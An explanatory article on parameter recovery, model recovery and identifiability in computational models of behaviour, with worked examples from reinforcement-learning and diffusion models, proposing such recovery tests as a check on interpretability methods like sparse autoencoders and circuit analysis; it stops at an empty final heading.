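# Parameter and Model Recovery from Cognitive Science as a Check on Interpretability Methods

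## Inferring a hidden mechanism in minds and in neural networks

Parameter recovery and model recovery are two checks that cognitive scientists run on their methods. Researchers who study how people learn from reward cannot observe the learning itself, only the choices people make. They therefore write a mathematical model of a process that could have produced those choices and fit it to the data. Before trusting the fit, they simulate choices from a process they chose themselves, run the same fitting procedure on the simulated choices, and check whether it recovers that process.

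Interpretability is the part of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Like cognitive scientists, interpretability researchers infer a hidden process from evidence, and they can test their methods in the same way. Both fields try to identify the generating mechanism, the process that actually produced the data or the network's output. The researcher knows this mechanism in a simulation, but nobody knows it in the real case.

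### A computational model of behaviour

A computational model of behaviour is a set of equations linking what an experimenter can observe (stimuli, outcomes, past experience) to what the participant does next. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, treat each such model as a hypothesis about the algorithm behind the behaviour. In their running example, the two-armed bandit task, a participant chooses 1,000 times between two slot machines. Machine 1 gives one point with probability 0.2 and machine 2 with probability 0.8; otherwise they give nothing. The participant does not know these probabilities at the start and has to learn which machine is better.

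One candidate explanation is the Rescorla-Wagner model. It keeps a value Q for each machine, an estimate of what that machine pays, which starts at zero. After each choice the model updates the value of the chosen machine using the reward r, which is 1 or 0:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the machine's payout minus the model's estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each outcome moves the estimate. With α = 0.1, a first win on machine 2 raises its value from 0 to 0.1, and a second win raises it to 0.19. With α = 1, the value equals the last outcome.

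The model also needs a rule for turning values into choices. The usual one is the softmax rule, which gives machine k the probability

P(k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the machines. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, controls how strictly choices follow values. At β = 0 the model picks at random whatever it has learned, and as β grows it picks the higher-valued machine almost every time. With β = 5 and values of 0 and 0.19, it picks machine 2 about 72% of the time. Both α and β affect how quickly performance improves and how good it eventually gets, so it is not obvious in advance that an experiment can tell their effects apart (parameter recovery is the check for this).

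Rescorla-Wagner has rivals. Wilson and Collins consider four:

- a participant who presses buttons at random, perhaps with a bias towards one side;
- a noisy "win-stay-lose-shift" rule, which repeats a rewarded choice and switches after an unrewarded one;
- a "choice kernel", which tracks how often the participant has recently picked each machine and tends to repeat those picks regardless of reward;
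- a combination of Rescorla-Wagner and the choice kernel, with four free parameters instead of two.

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that make the participant's actual choices most probable. The procedure goes through the experiment one trial at a time. It feeds the model the choices and rewards up to that point and notes the probability that the model assigns to the choice the participant then made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. Because a product of a thousand small numbers is too small for a computer to handle well, researchers add up logarithms instead:

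LL = Σₜ log P(choice at trial t | choices and rewards before t, parameters)

A model that assigns probability 0.5 to every choice gets a log-likelihood of 1,000 × log 0.5, or about −693, and better models get closer to zero. A search algorithm adjusts α and β until the log-likelihood stops rising. It can stop at a local peak, so the standard advice is to run it from many starting points and keep the best result.

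Comparing models takes one more step, because extra parameters almost always improve the fit. As an extreme case, Wilson and Collins imagine a model with one parameter per trial, each of which records what the participant chose on that trial. It would fit perfectly and tell us nothing about how the participant chose. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore charges for parameters:

BIC = −2·LL + k·log T

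Here k is the number of free parameters and T is the number of trials, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 1,000 trials, log T is about 6.9, so BIC prefers the four-parameter combination only if its log-likelihood is more than about 6.9 units higher than Rescorla-Wagner's. Other criteria penalize extra parameters by different amounts, and statisticians disagree about which criterion is best. All of them rank only the models that somebody thought to include. Even when the right model is among them, it may not rank first, and model recovery is the way to check whether it does.

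A fitted model also estimates quantities that nobody observed, such as the value of each machine on each trial. Neuroscientists look for brain signals that rise and fall with these estimates. Interpretability researchers look for similar hidden variables, though they can search the whole system directly.

### What interpretability researchers infer

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its weights are numbers learned in training that stay fixed while it runs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. In a language model, each layer has a long list of activations for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Anyone with access to the network can print all of these activations, but it is hard to work out what they mean.

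A **feature** is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. Some language models, for example, have a direction linked to refusal, and pushing the activations along it makes the model more likely to refuse a request. Single neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods up to mid-2026, still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models.

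**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Given an activation vector h, it produces a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and rebuilds h by adding up the dictionary entries D in those proportions. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the coefficients, weighted by λ, which the researcher chooses. Training usually keeps the dictionary entries at a fixed length, because longer entries with smaller coefficients would otherwise lower the second term without making the coefficients sparser. For the word "bank" in a sentence about loans, one might hope that an entry for financial institutions is active while an entry for rivers stays at zero. People or other language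 models have to add these labels afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate each entry most.

A **circuit** is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose carries out a given behaviour. The standard example is induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern. After the sequence A B C A B, the network should predict C. In a small two-layer transformer (the architecture behind most language models), two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, do this together. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about B. At the latest B, the second head attends to the position containing that information and raises the probability of the token there, which is C.

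An intervention replaces part of a network's internal activity with other values to see how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, an average, or the activity from a run on a different input. *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?* (Budding and Zednik, 2024) describes a test for induction in which researchers knocked out the induction heads in a language model, which significantly reduced its ability to learn from examples in the text.

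Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when everything outside the circuit is replaced. Suppose the full network favours the correct answer over a wrong one by 4 units, the circuit alone favours it by 3, and a network with everything replaced has no preference. A common scoring method gives this circuit 75%. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

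**Causal abstraction** is a relation between a network and a simple algorithm in which interventions on the algorithm and on matching parts of the network have matching effects. Budding and Zednik explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = X + Y and then adds Z. To test this, researchers need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, so that they can locate S. They run the network on 1, 2, 3 and again on 4, 5, 6, then copy the activity that supposedly holds S from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12, because S is now 9 and Z is still 3. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share (from 0 to 1) of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output under the same swap.

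### The two inferences compared

| | Cognitive modelling | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Choices and rewards, trial by trial | Inputs, activations and outputs, with and without interventions |
| Candidate explanations | Models such as Rescorla-Wagner or the choice kernel | Dictionaries of features; circuits; simple algorithms with an alignment map |
| Fitting procedure | Search for the parameter values with the highest likelihood | Train a sparse autoencoder; search for a circuit; search for or train an alignment map |
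| Score | Log-likelihood, BIC | Reconstruction error and sparsity; faithfulness; IIA |
| Truth | The process in the participant's mind, unknown | The computation in the network, available in full as numbers but not in terms a person can follow |

The analogy is weakest in the row for scores. A log-likelihood is the log-probability of the data under a model, and the interpretability scores are not log-probabilities of data. The closest equivalent to BIC's penalty on parameters is the preference for sparse dictionaries and small circuits. But a formula sets BIC's penalty, whereas the researcher chooses the sparsity weight λ or decides how small a circuit has to be.

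The main difference between the fields is that interpretability researchers can read and change every weight and activation in a network, while psychologists have no comparable access to a mind. An interpretability researcher can rerun the same network on the same input a thousand times, changing one number each time, which no psychologist can do with a participant. Even with this access, researchers still need recovery studies to test whether their methods can find the mechanism.

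Knowing every number in a trained network does not by itself explain how the network works. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) points out that, without further interpretation, the only "algorithm" one can name in a trained network is the full sequence of its arithmetic operations. Every network can be described this way, and the description doesn't explain any of them. Similarly, researchers have mapped all the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans*, but *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) notes that the map alone was not enough to explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behaviour.

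Interventions reveal more than reading does, but they can show that a component matters without showing what it does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of factual recall in a GPT model. Researchers had located layers in the middle of the network that carried factual information, which suggested that editing those layers could change a fact. Later work found that success in locating a fact did not guarantee success in editing it. Vilas and colleagues suspect that researchers had assigned the layers the wrong role because nobody had spelled out, step by step, how the network produced its answer.

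Several different explanations may also pass every test anyone has run. Access to a network's internals rules out some explanations, often many, but the researcher still decides what counts as a component, how large the dictionary should be and which algorithms to try. Any of these choices can be wrong even when the resulting explanation scores well.

### The state of the field and earlier proposals to borrow

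Sparse autoencoders now extract millions of features from a single model, and software can propose circuits automatically, but the evaluation of interpretability methods has lagged behind. Barez and colleagues find that researchers often judge methods by whether the results look plausible, report results on hand-picked examples, and leave out simple baselines such as random activations. Different methods also come with incompatible metrics, which makes them hard to compare.

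In one test, researchers replaced part of each layer's computation in an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. The survey reports this result cautiously because the network was small and top-prediction agreement is a coarse measure.

As a remedy, Barez and colleagues propose to evaluate every method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores agree with the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it accounts for, whether its findings hold up under a new random seed or a rephrased input, whether the components it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. This would be an improvement. But researchers can compute all of these measures on a network whose mechanism nobody knows, so a method could score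 well on them and still describe the wrong mechanism, an error that a test against a known mechanism could reveal.

Several groups argued in 2024 that interpretability should learn from the sciences of the mind. They drew mostly on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. He et al. (2024) illustrate the levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it adds the rightmost digits first and carries. At the implementation level, it may be a set of gears or a silicon chip. He et al. recommend that interpretability researchers state which level a claim belongs to, and they survey neuroscience methods for each level.

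Vilas and colleagues use a similar scheme to argue that finding a component with a causal effect is only part of a mechanistic explanation. As evidence, they cite speech research, in which neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech but understood what the parts did only after somebody proposed a sequence of computational steps for them to carry out.

Davies and Khakzar compare the current shift in AI research to psychology's move in the 1960s from studying behaviour alone to studying mental representations and processes. They separate research on what a network represents from research on the operations it performs. Budding and Zednik's proposal is the closest to the modelling described above. They want explanations of AI systems to take the form of cognitive models, which must reproduce the system's behaviour and correspond to structures inside it that researchers can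 intervene on. They see circuit analysis and causal abstraction as promising first examples.

Recovery studies are a fairly modest part of what interpretability could borrow from cognitive science. They require a mechanism known in advance, a procedure that is supposed to find it, and a way to compare the procedure's result with the known mechanism. They do not depend on Marr's levels or on the view that networks resemble minds. In the simplest version used in cognitive science, researchers simulate data from a single model and check whether fitting that model to the data returns the parameter values they used.

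## Parameter recovery and identifiability

A parameter recovery study tests one model together with one fitting procedure. For the Rescorla-Wagner model and the two-armed bandit task, it has four steps:

1. Choose true values of the learning rate α and the inverse temperature β for a simulated learner.
2. Simulate the experiment. On each trial, the program picks a machine with the softmax probabilities, draws a reward and updates the value of the chosen machine.
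3. Fit the same model to the simulated choices and rewards, without giving the fitting code the true values.
4. Compare the estimates of α and β with the true values.

The researcher repeats these steps for hundreds of simulated learners with different true values. The simulation should match the real experiment closely, because the result applies only to that design. *How sleeping minds decide*, a recent study of how people classify words while asleep, used 30 recovery runs, each with exactly as many simulated trials per participant, word type and sleep stage as the real data. The recovery analysis covers only the participants with narcolepsy, because the healthy participants had completed too few trials in the lighter stages of sleep, only three to five per condition.

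The choice of true values also matters. Wilson and Collins recommend using the range found by fitting the real data or the range from earlier studies, or, for a completely new model, as wide a range as possible. Preserving the way parameters vary together in real people also helps. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters*, which studied choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later, did this by sampling 100 whole combinations of parameter values per model from fits to real participants. It then simulated the experiment 100 times with each combination, which shows how much the estimates vary when the true values stay the same.

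### Reading the results

Wilson and Collins ran the procedure on 1,000 simulated learners, each with 1,000 trials on the bandit task. They drew α uniformly between 0 and 1, and β from an exponential distribution. The estimates agreed fairly well with the true values. Agreement for β was best between 1 and 10, and errors of more than 0.25 in α were more common when β was outside that range.

When β is close to 0, the learner picks almost at random, so α has hardly any effect on the choices. When β is already large, raising it further hardly changes the choices. Once the learner has found that the machines pay 0.8 and 0.2, a learner with a β of 10 chooses the better one 99.8% of the time, and one with a β of 20 does so more than 99.99% of the time, a difference of two or three choices over 1,000 trials. Poor recovery at a β of 30 does no harm if the real participants' estimates of β all lie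 between 1 and 10.

Recovery studies usually report the correlation between true and estimated values. On one common scale, a correlation below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is fair, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. But correlation doesn't measure bias. It would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true value. It also depends on how widely the researcher spread the true values, since learners who differ a lot are easier to rank. A plot of estimated against true values shows both problems, and whether recovery holds only in part of the range.

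Researchers should also check for correlations among the estimates. In the simulation above, the true values of α and β were independent, so if learners with low estimates of α tended to have high estimates of β, the fitting procedure must have produced that pattern. This can happen because a change in one parameter can partly make up for a change in the other. A researcher who found the same pattern in real participants could easily mistake it for a psychological fact.

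Wilson and Collins note that poor recovery can also come from a bug in the code, which they consider fairly likely from their own experience, or from an experiment with too little data for the model. They also suggest using recovery to plan group comparisons. To check whether a study could detect a lower learning rate in patients, for example, a researcher can simulate patients and controls with a chosen difference in α, fit the model to the simulated data and count how often a statistical test detects the difference.

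A parameter that nobody cares about can spoil the estimates of the others. Wilson and Collins demonstrated this with learners who had a side bias B, a fixed preference for the left machine:

P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(Q_right − Q_left − B)))

With β = 5 and B = 0.2, such a learner picks the left machine 73% of the time even when the two values are equal. The simulated learners played ten pairs of machines for 50 trials each. Wilson and Collins fitted the data with and without B in the model. Leaving B out made the estimates of both α and β much worse. The smaller model cannot represent a steady preference for one side, so it fits many of the resulting choices as noise, which distorts β and then α. An ordinary recovery study would have missed this problem because it would have left the side bias out of the simulated learners too.

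### Structural and practical identifiability

A model's parameters are identifiable if only one set of values is compatible with the evidence under the stated assumptions. Identifiability can fail in two ways that need different remedies.

A model is **structurally identifiable** in a given experiment if different parameter values always imply different probability distributions over the data:

θ₁ ≠ θ₂ implies p(data | θ₁) ≠ p(data | θ₂)

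Here θ is a complete set of parameter values. If two values of θ imply the same distribution, researchers cannot tell them apart with any amount of data from that experiment. **Practical identifiability** is the degree to which a realistic number of trials lets researchers estimate the parameters with useful precision.

A small extension of the Rescorla-Wagner model is enough to break structural identifiability. Suppose people differ in how much they care about a point, and let a new parameter ρ scale the reward:

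Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Both values start at zero. Let q be the value that the original model, without ρ, would compute from the same choices and rewards. At the start, Q = ρq, because both are zero. If Q = ρq before an update, then afterwards

Q = ρq + α(ρr − ρq) = ρ[q + α(r − q)]

which is ρ times the updated q. So Q equals ρq on every trial. The softmax rule uses only the product βQ, which equals βρq, so the choices depend on β and ρ only through βρ. A learner with β = 2 and ρ = 3 and a learner with β = 6 and ρ = 1 have the same choice probabilities on every trial of every possible experiment of this kind. After two wins on machine 2 with α = 0.1, for example, q is 0.19 and both learners pick machine 2 with a probability of 76%.

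A small example shows the effect on the likelihood. Suppose 100 learners, each with a known α of 0.1, have to play machine 2 twice, and all of them win both times. Each then makes one free choice, and 76 pick machine 2. The table gives the log-likelihood of these 100 free choices for 16 combinations of β and ρ.

| | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 3 | ρ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | −64.8 | −61.2 | −58.5 | **−55.1** |
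| β = 2 | −61.2 | −56.6 | **−55.1** | −64.5 |
| β = 3 | −58.5 | **−55.1** | −57.7 | −85.3 |
| β = 6 | **−55.1** | −64.5 | −85.3 | −164.3 |

The best fits form a ridge along the diagonal, where βρ = 6. A search algorithm that climbs this surface stops wherever it first reaches the top of the ridge, so different starting points give different values of β and ρ with the same log-likelihood. This pattern is a useful warning sign in real fits. In a recovery study, the estimates of β and ρ would scatter widely and correlate negatively, but their product could be quite accurate.

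The product βρ is structurally identifiable, but 100 choices do not determine it precisely. An approximate 95% interval, which includes all values whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum, runs from about 3.7 to 8.6. With 10,000 choices in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about 5.8 to 6.3. But more data would not help determine whether β is 2 or 6.

A structurally identifiable model can still be almost useless in practice. Suppose both machines start with a known value of 0.5 that ρ does not scale. Then Q is no longer ρ times q, so the argument above fails, and β and ρ have separate effects in principle. But the influence of a machine's starting value is multiplied by 1 − α each time the learner plays that machine. With α = 0.1, less than 1% of it remains after 50 plays. Only the first few choices help separate β from ρ, and each participant makes them only once.

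Researchers can tell which kind of problem they have by simulating more data, or data without noise. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation*, a recent test of tasks that measure motivation, simulated data both with and without noise. In its preference task, the simulations with noise recovered the average value a person placed on a set of items well, but not the variability between items. Removing the noise further improved recovery of the averages, so noise probably explains most of their remaining error. Recovery of the variability was still only modest, which suggests that the model has more parameters than the task can determine.

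Researchers often check for problems of precision by repeating the recovery with a realistic number of trials. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, a study of how people judge their own decisions, all six parameters recovered with correlations above 0.97 when each simulated participant completed 25,000 trials. With 200 trials, as in one of the actual experiments, the correlation for one parameter fell to 0.85. A researcher who ran only the larger simulation would have missed this small drop.

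### Removing an ambiguity

The simplest way to remove a ridge is to fix one of the parameters. Setting ρ = 1 reduces the model above to ordinary Rescorla-Wagner, which fits just as well, but the meaning of β changes. If patients have a lower β than controls, they may choose less consistently or care less about the points, and we cannot tell which from their choices. Fixing the length of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries removes a similar ambiguity.

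Another option is to reparameterise the model and estimate only the product βρ, instead of β and ρ separately. This is often the more honest choice, because the data can determine the product.

New kinds of data can separate parameters that choices alone cannot. The **diffusion model**, which psychologists use for quick decisions between two options, predicts response times as well as choices. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate v is the average speed of accumulation, and the boundary separation a is the amount of evidence the person requires, often interpreted as caution. A further parameter, the non-decision time, covers seeing the stimulus and pressing the button. If accumulation starts midway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, then

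P(upper boundary) = 1 / (1 + exp(−av))

mean decision time = (a / 2v) · tanh(av / 2)

Now let β be the boundary separation and let the drift rate be ρ times the difference between the two values of q. The formula for choices becomes the softmax rule, and β and ρ again appear only as a product. But the decision time also depends on a/v, the ratio of boundary separation to drift rate. The learner with β = 6 and ρ = 1 takes nine times as long to decide as the learner with β = 2 and ρ = 3, so response times distinguish the two. If β and ρ both scaled the drift rate, response times would also depend only on their product and could not distinguish these learners.

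Recovery also depends on how much of the new data researchers use. Lerche and Voss (2020), in *When accuracy rates and mean response times lead to false conclusions*, simulated the diffusion model with a million combinations of drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time. Of these, 670 produced an accuracy of about 94% and a mean response time of about 550 milliseconds. One had a boundary separation of 0.965, a drift rate of 2.84 and a non-decision time of 0.4 seconds. Another had a boundary separation of 1.67, a drift rate of 1.6 and a non-decision time of 0.1 seconds, which describes a more cautious person who processes information more slowly but needs much less time for everything besides the decision. The full distributions of response times had different shapes, so the ambiguity came from reducing the data to two averages.

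Even with full distributions, the diffusion model has a scale ambiguity. Doubling the drift rate, the boundary separation and the noise together leaves every choice and response time the same, so researchers conventionally fix the noise at 1. In *Parameter identifiability in evidence-accumulation models*, Lüken, Heathcote and colleagues (2025) simulated the diffusion model and a related model, the linear ballistic accumulator, with error rates from 0 to 50%, taking most of the true parameter values from fits to 17 published experiments. They found that when participants make few errors, accumulation rates and decision thresholds trade off against each other and parameter recovery is poor in both models, even with the scale fixed.

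As a remedy, Lüken and colleagues recommend making the task difficult enough that participants make errors on 15–35% of trials in a short experiment, or 5–35% in a long one. (They simulated 150 to 200 trials for the short experiments and 1,200 for the long ones.) This is a problem for some published analyses, which used data with extremely low error rates. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the model before designing the task, and *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling* (Boag, Innes et al., 2025) offers guidance on how to do that.

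### Established models that recover badly

Psychologists had used several of the following models for years before anyone checked systematically whether their parameters could be recovered.

The full diffusion model, for example, lets the drift rate, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from trial to trial. Researchers added these three variability parameters because without them the model cannot explain why errors are sometimes slower and sometimes faster than correct responses. In *Estimating across-trial variability parameters of the Diffusion Decision Model*, Boehm, Annis and colleagues (2018) invited specialists to estimate the parameters of three simulated data sets with their preferred methods. In the simplest data set, one simulated participant completed 1,000 trials at each of three levels of difficulty, and the specialists received the true values of the main parameters.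 In another data set of the same size, they had to estimate all the parameters.

All the methods estimated the main parameters precisely and also recovered the variability of the non-decision time. Their estimates of the variability of the drift rate and starting point were very uncertain. Boehm and colleagues did not intend this as a comprehensive recovery study, and three data sets are too few for general conclusions. But earlier results from real participants also suggest that the variability parameters are hard to estimate. In one large study of word recognition, 819 people completed an average of more than 3,000 trials each over two sessions. The main parameters correlated at 0.65 to 0.74 between the sessions, and the three variability parameters at only 0.39 to 0.50. Some of the inconsistency may reflect real changes in people between sessions.

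The parameters of the **leaky competing accumulator** are harder still to recover. The model has an accumulator for each option, which gradually loses evidence (leakage) and suppresses the others (inhibition). It is popular because groups of neurons behave similarly. Miletić and colleagues tested various fitting methods in *Parameter recovery for the Leaky Competing Accumulator model* (2017) and found it extremely difficult to recover the parameters faithfully. One reason is that the likelihood has no formula, so researchers have to approximate it by simulation. The other is that the accumulation rate, leakage and inhibition trade off strongly against one another.

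A simplified version of the model without noise shows where part of the trade-off comes from. Let x₁ and x₂ be the evidence in two accumulators, I₁ and I₂ their inputs, k the leakage and w the inhibition:

dx₁/dt = I₁ − kx₁ − wx₂

dx₂/dt = I₂ − kx₂ − wx₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the gap between the accumulators changes:

d(x₁ − x₂)/dt = (I₁ − I₂) − (k − w)(x₁ − x₂)

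The gap between x₁ and x₂ depends only on the difference between leakage and inhibition, so raising both by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. The total evidence x₁ + x₂ does change, so the two settings are not strictly equivalent, but a researcher has much less information for telling them apart than the number of parameters would suggest.

Miletić and colleagues recommend very large amounts of data, a sampling algorithm suited to correlated parameters, and limits on the parameter values where possible. Others have changed the model or the task. In *Measuring Inhibition Using Evidence Accumulation Models*, Wang removes leakage to see whether inhibition then becomes recoverable. In *A parameter recovery assessment of a wide class of evidence accumulation models*, Murrow and Holmes keep leakage in a simpler model with a single accumulator and simulate a task in which the evidence reverses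 during a trial. For example, a grid of flashing pixels might be 55% blue at first and 55% orange later. A person with strong leakage soon loses the early evidence for blue, while a person with weak leakage has to overcome it, so the two should respond differently to the reversal.

Models in which people become less cautious as time passes have similar problems. *A parameter recovery assessment of time-variant models of decision-making* covers five of them. Recovery was most robust for a diffusion model whose boundaries move toward each other at a constant rate, followed by a model with a growing urgency signal and leakage. Recovery was inadequate for the other three.

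The evidence is more mixed for models of conflict tasks. In the flanker task, a participant must identify the middle letter in a row and ignore the others, which are sometimes linked to the opposite response. White, Servant and Logan tested three models of this task in 2018. The shrinking spotlight model has five parameters and assumes that attention gradually narrows onto the middle letter. The diffusion model for conflict tasks has six and adds an automatic response to a controlled one. The dual-stage two-phase model has seven and assumes that a second, more selective stage of attention can take over during a trial. For each model, White and colleagues drew 100 sets of true parameter values and simulated samples of 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 trials.

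Recovery was reasonable on average but varied a lot between parameters, and the seven-parameter model did worst. In the spotlight model, the initial width of attention and the speed at which it narrows traded off against each other, because a wide spotlight that narrows quickly reaches the central letter at about the same time as a small one that narrows slowly. The ratio of width to speed recovered much better than the speed alone. Another research group judged these results generally poor and stopped using all three models.

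That may have been premature, because Hübner and Pelzer (2020), in *Improving parameter recovery for conflict drift-diffusion models*, showed that the search algorithm caused part of the problem. After largely replicating the earlier results with 500 sets of true values per model, they replaced the 20 random starting points of each search with the 20 best points from a grid that covered the whole parameter space. With random starting points, the search kept stopping in the wrong place, so going from 50 to 5,000 trials reduced the average error of the seven-parameter model only from 22.6% to 19.0% of each parameter's range. With the grid, the same increase in trials reduced the error from 19.7% to 12.4%.

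Hübner and Pelzer also checked whether the simulated data sets with the best fits had the most accurate parameter estimates. The correlation between fit and accuracy was close to zero in almost every condition. A researcher with real data can measure only the fit, so this result is a strong argument for running the recovery study.

The same difficulties occur in models of risky choice. In a common version of cumulative prospect theory, a gain of x has the value x^g and a loss of x has the value −λx^h. The parameter λ is supposed to measure loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Suppose g is 0.8, h is 0.9 and λ is 1. A loss of 100 then counts 1.58 times as much as a gain of 100, even though a λ of 1 is supposed to mean no loss aversion. The ratio rises only from 1.48 to 1.70 as the amounts rise from 50 to 200, so a person with equal exponents and a λ of 1.58 would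 make very similar choices. Nilsson and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the theory can produce loss aversion without λ in this way unless researchers constrain the parameters, for instance by making g and h equal.

*Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition* (Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, 2020) traces many such problems to a common design, in which one equation assigns subjective values and another turns them into choice probabilities. With g = 1, the difference in value between gains of 100 and 50 is 50. With g = 0.8 it is about 17, and tripling the sensitivity of the choice rule almost makes up for the change. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found strong correlations between such parameters in cumulative prospect theory and in prominent models of categorisation and memory. The correlations made it harder to detect both group differences and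 associations between parameters and other measures. Changing how the models represent error, for example by letting parameters vary randomly, reduced the problem.

### When a simpler, wrong model works better

Van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects*, found that a simpler model can be a better choice than the most realistic model whose parameters researchers can recover. The EZ diffusion model leaves out all variability between trials. It calculates drift rate, boundary separation and non-decision time directly from the percentage of correct responses and the mean and variance of response times, without searching for best-fitting values.

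The three researchers used the full diffusion model to simulate experiments with two groups of participants. The groups had 10 to 50 participants each, with 50, 100 or 200 trials per participant, and differed in one parameter by 0.5, 0.8 or 1.2 standard deviations. The researchers simulated each combination 100 times, estimated the parameters with both the full model and the EZ model, and tested whether the groups differed. The EZ model detected differences in drift rate and boundary separation more often than the full model, even though the full model had generated the data. The two models were equally good at detecting differences in non-decision time. False alarms were rare with both models, so they don't explain the EZ model's advantage.

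The explanation is a trade-off between bias and variance. With so few trials, the full model's extra parameters fit noise, and its drift rate estimates scatter more widely from person to person. The EZ estimates are biased but scatter less. A comparison between groups depends on the size of the difference relative to the scatter, and a bias that affects both groups equally cancels out. To check whether a poor search had caused the full model's worse performance, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues also fitted a simple diffusion model with the same search algorithm, and it performed almost exactly as well as EZ.

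The result depends on the purpose of the study. Researchers who want the actual drift rate should be careful with the EZ model. The simulated experiments were also very simple, and van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues suspect that the full model would do better with several conditions that share most of their parameters. A recovery study should therefore test the conclusion the researcher intends to draw. If that conclusion is that two groups differ, the accuracy of each person's estimate matters only indirectly.

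### Simulation-based calibration

The comparisons so far mostly concern single best estimates. Bayesian methods return a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each parameter value in light of the data and of a prior distribution chosen beforehand. Software usually represents it by a large number of random draws. In 2018, Talts and colleagues proposed simulation-based calibration as a test of whether the software computes this distribution correctly:

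1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior distribution.
2. Simulate a data set with θ*.
3. Let the software produce L independent draws from the posterior distribution for that data set.
4. Count how many of the L draws are smaller than θ*. This count, from 0 to L, is the rank of the true value.

Over many repetitions, all ranks should occur equally often. Among simulations that produce the same data set, the true values by definition follow the posterior distribution for that data set. If the software works, its L draws come from the same distribution. The true value is then one of L + 1 draws and is equally likely to have any position in the sorted list.

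With 99 draws per data set and 1,000 simulations, each tenth of the possible ranks should contain about 100 true values. Departures from this pattern help diagnose the error. If the true value is often below or above nearly all the draws, the computed distributions are too narrow and understate the uncertainty. If the ranks pile up in the middle, the distributions are too wide. If high ranks are more common than low ones, the estimates are too low on average.

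A method can pass this test and still reveal nothing about a parameter. If the software ignores the data and always returns draws from the prior distribution, the ranks are uniform because the true value also comes from the prior. The model with β and ρ also passes if the software works properly. Its posterior distribution stretches along the ridge, and the true combination is equally likely to have any rank among the draws. Calibration therefore checks the computation, but researchers still need to compare estimates with true values to see whether the data carry any information about each parameter.

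## Recovering known features with sparse autoencoders

Training a sparse autoencoder is a form of parameter estimation. The parameters are the feature directions, and the assumed generating mechanism is

x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + ε

Here x is an activation vector, fᵢ is the direction of feature i with length 1, aᵢ is the strength of that feature for the current input, and ε is noise. There are more features than dimensions, but only a few strengths are nonzero for any one input. To test recovery, researchers choose the directions, draw sparse strengths, add up the scaled directions and noise to get x, and train the autoencoder on x alone. Then they check whether its dictionary contains the directions they chose.

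The autoencoder computes its coefficients in one step, z = σ(Wx + b), where W and b are learned and σ sets small or negative values to zero. The standard loss is the one given earlier, ‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Many newer versions drop the λ‖z‖₁ penalty and control sparsity directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation, and a BatchTopK autoencoder keeps k per activation on average. L0 is the average number of nonzero coefficients per activation.

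The training loss doesn't include the true features, so researchers have to measure recovery separately. They can compare directions with cosine similarity, which is 1 when a dictionary entry points the same way as a true feature and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The entries come in arbitrary order, so researchers also have to decide which entry to compare with which feature. Some take the most similar entry for each feature. Others pair entries and features one to one, so that no entry counts as recovering several features, and choose the pairing with the highest average similarity.

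Precision (P) is the share of an entry's activations that occur when its feature is present, and recall (R) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the entry is active. The F1 score combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Explained variance is the share of the variation in x that the reconstruction captures. It measures only fit, and it is the only score here that doesn't require the true features.

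### How a wrong dictionary can fit better

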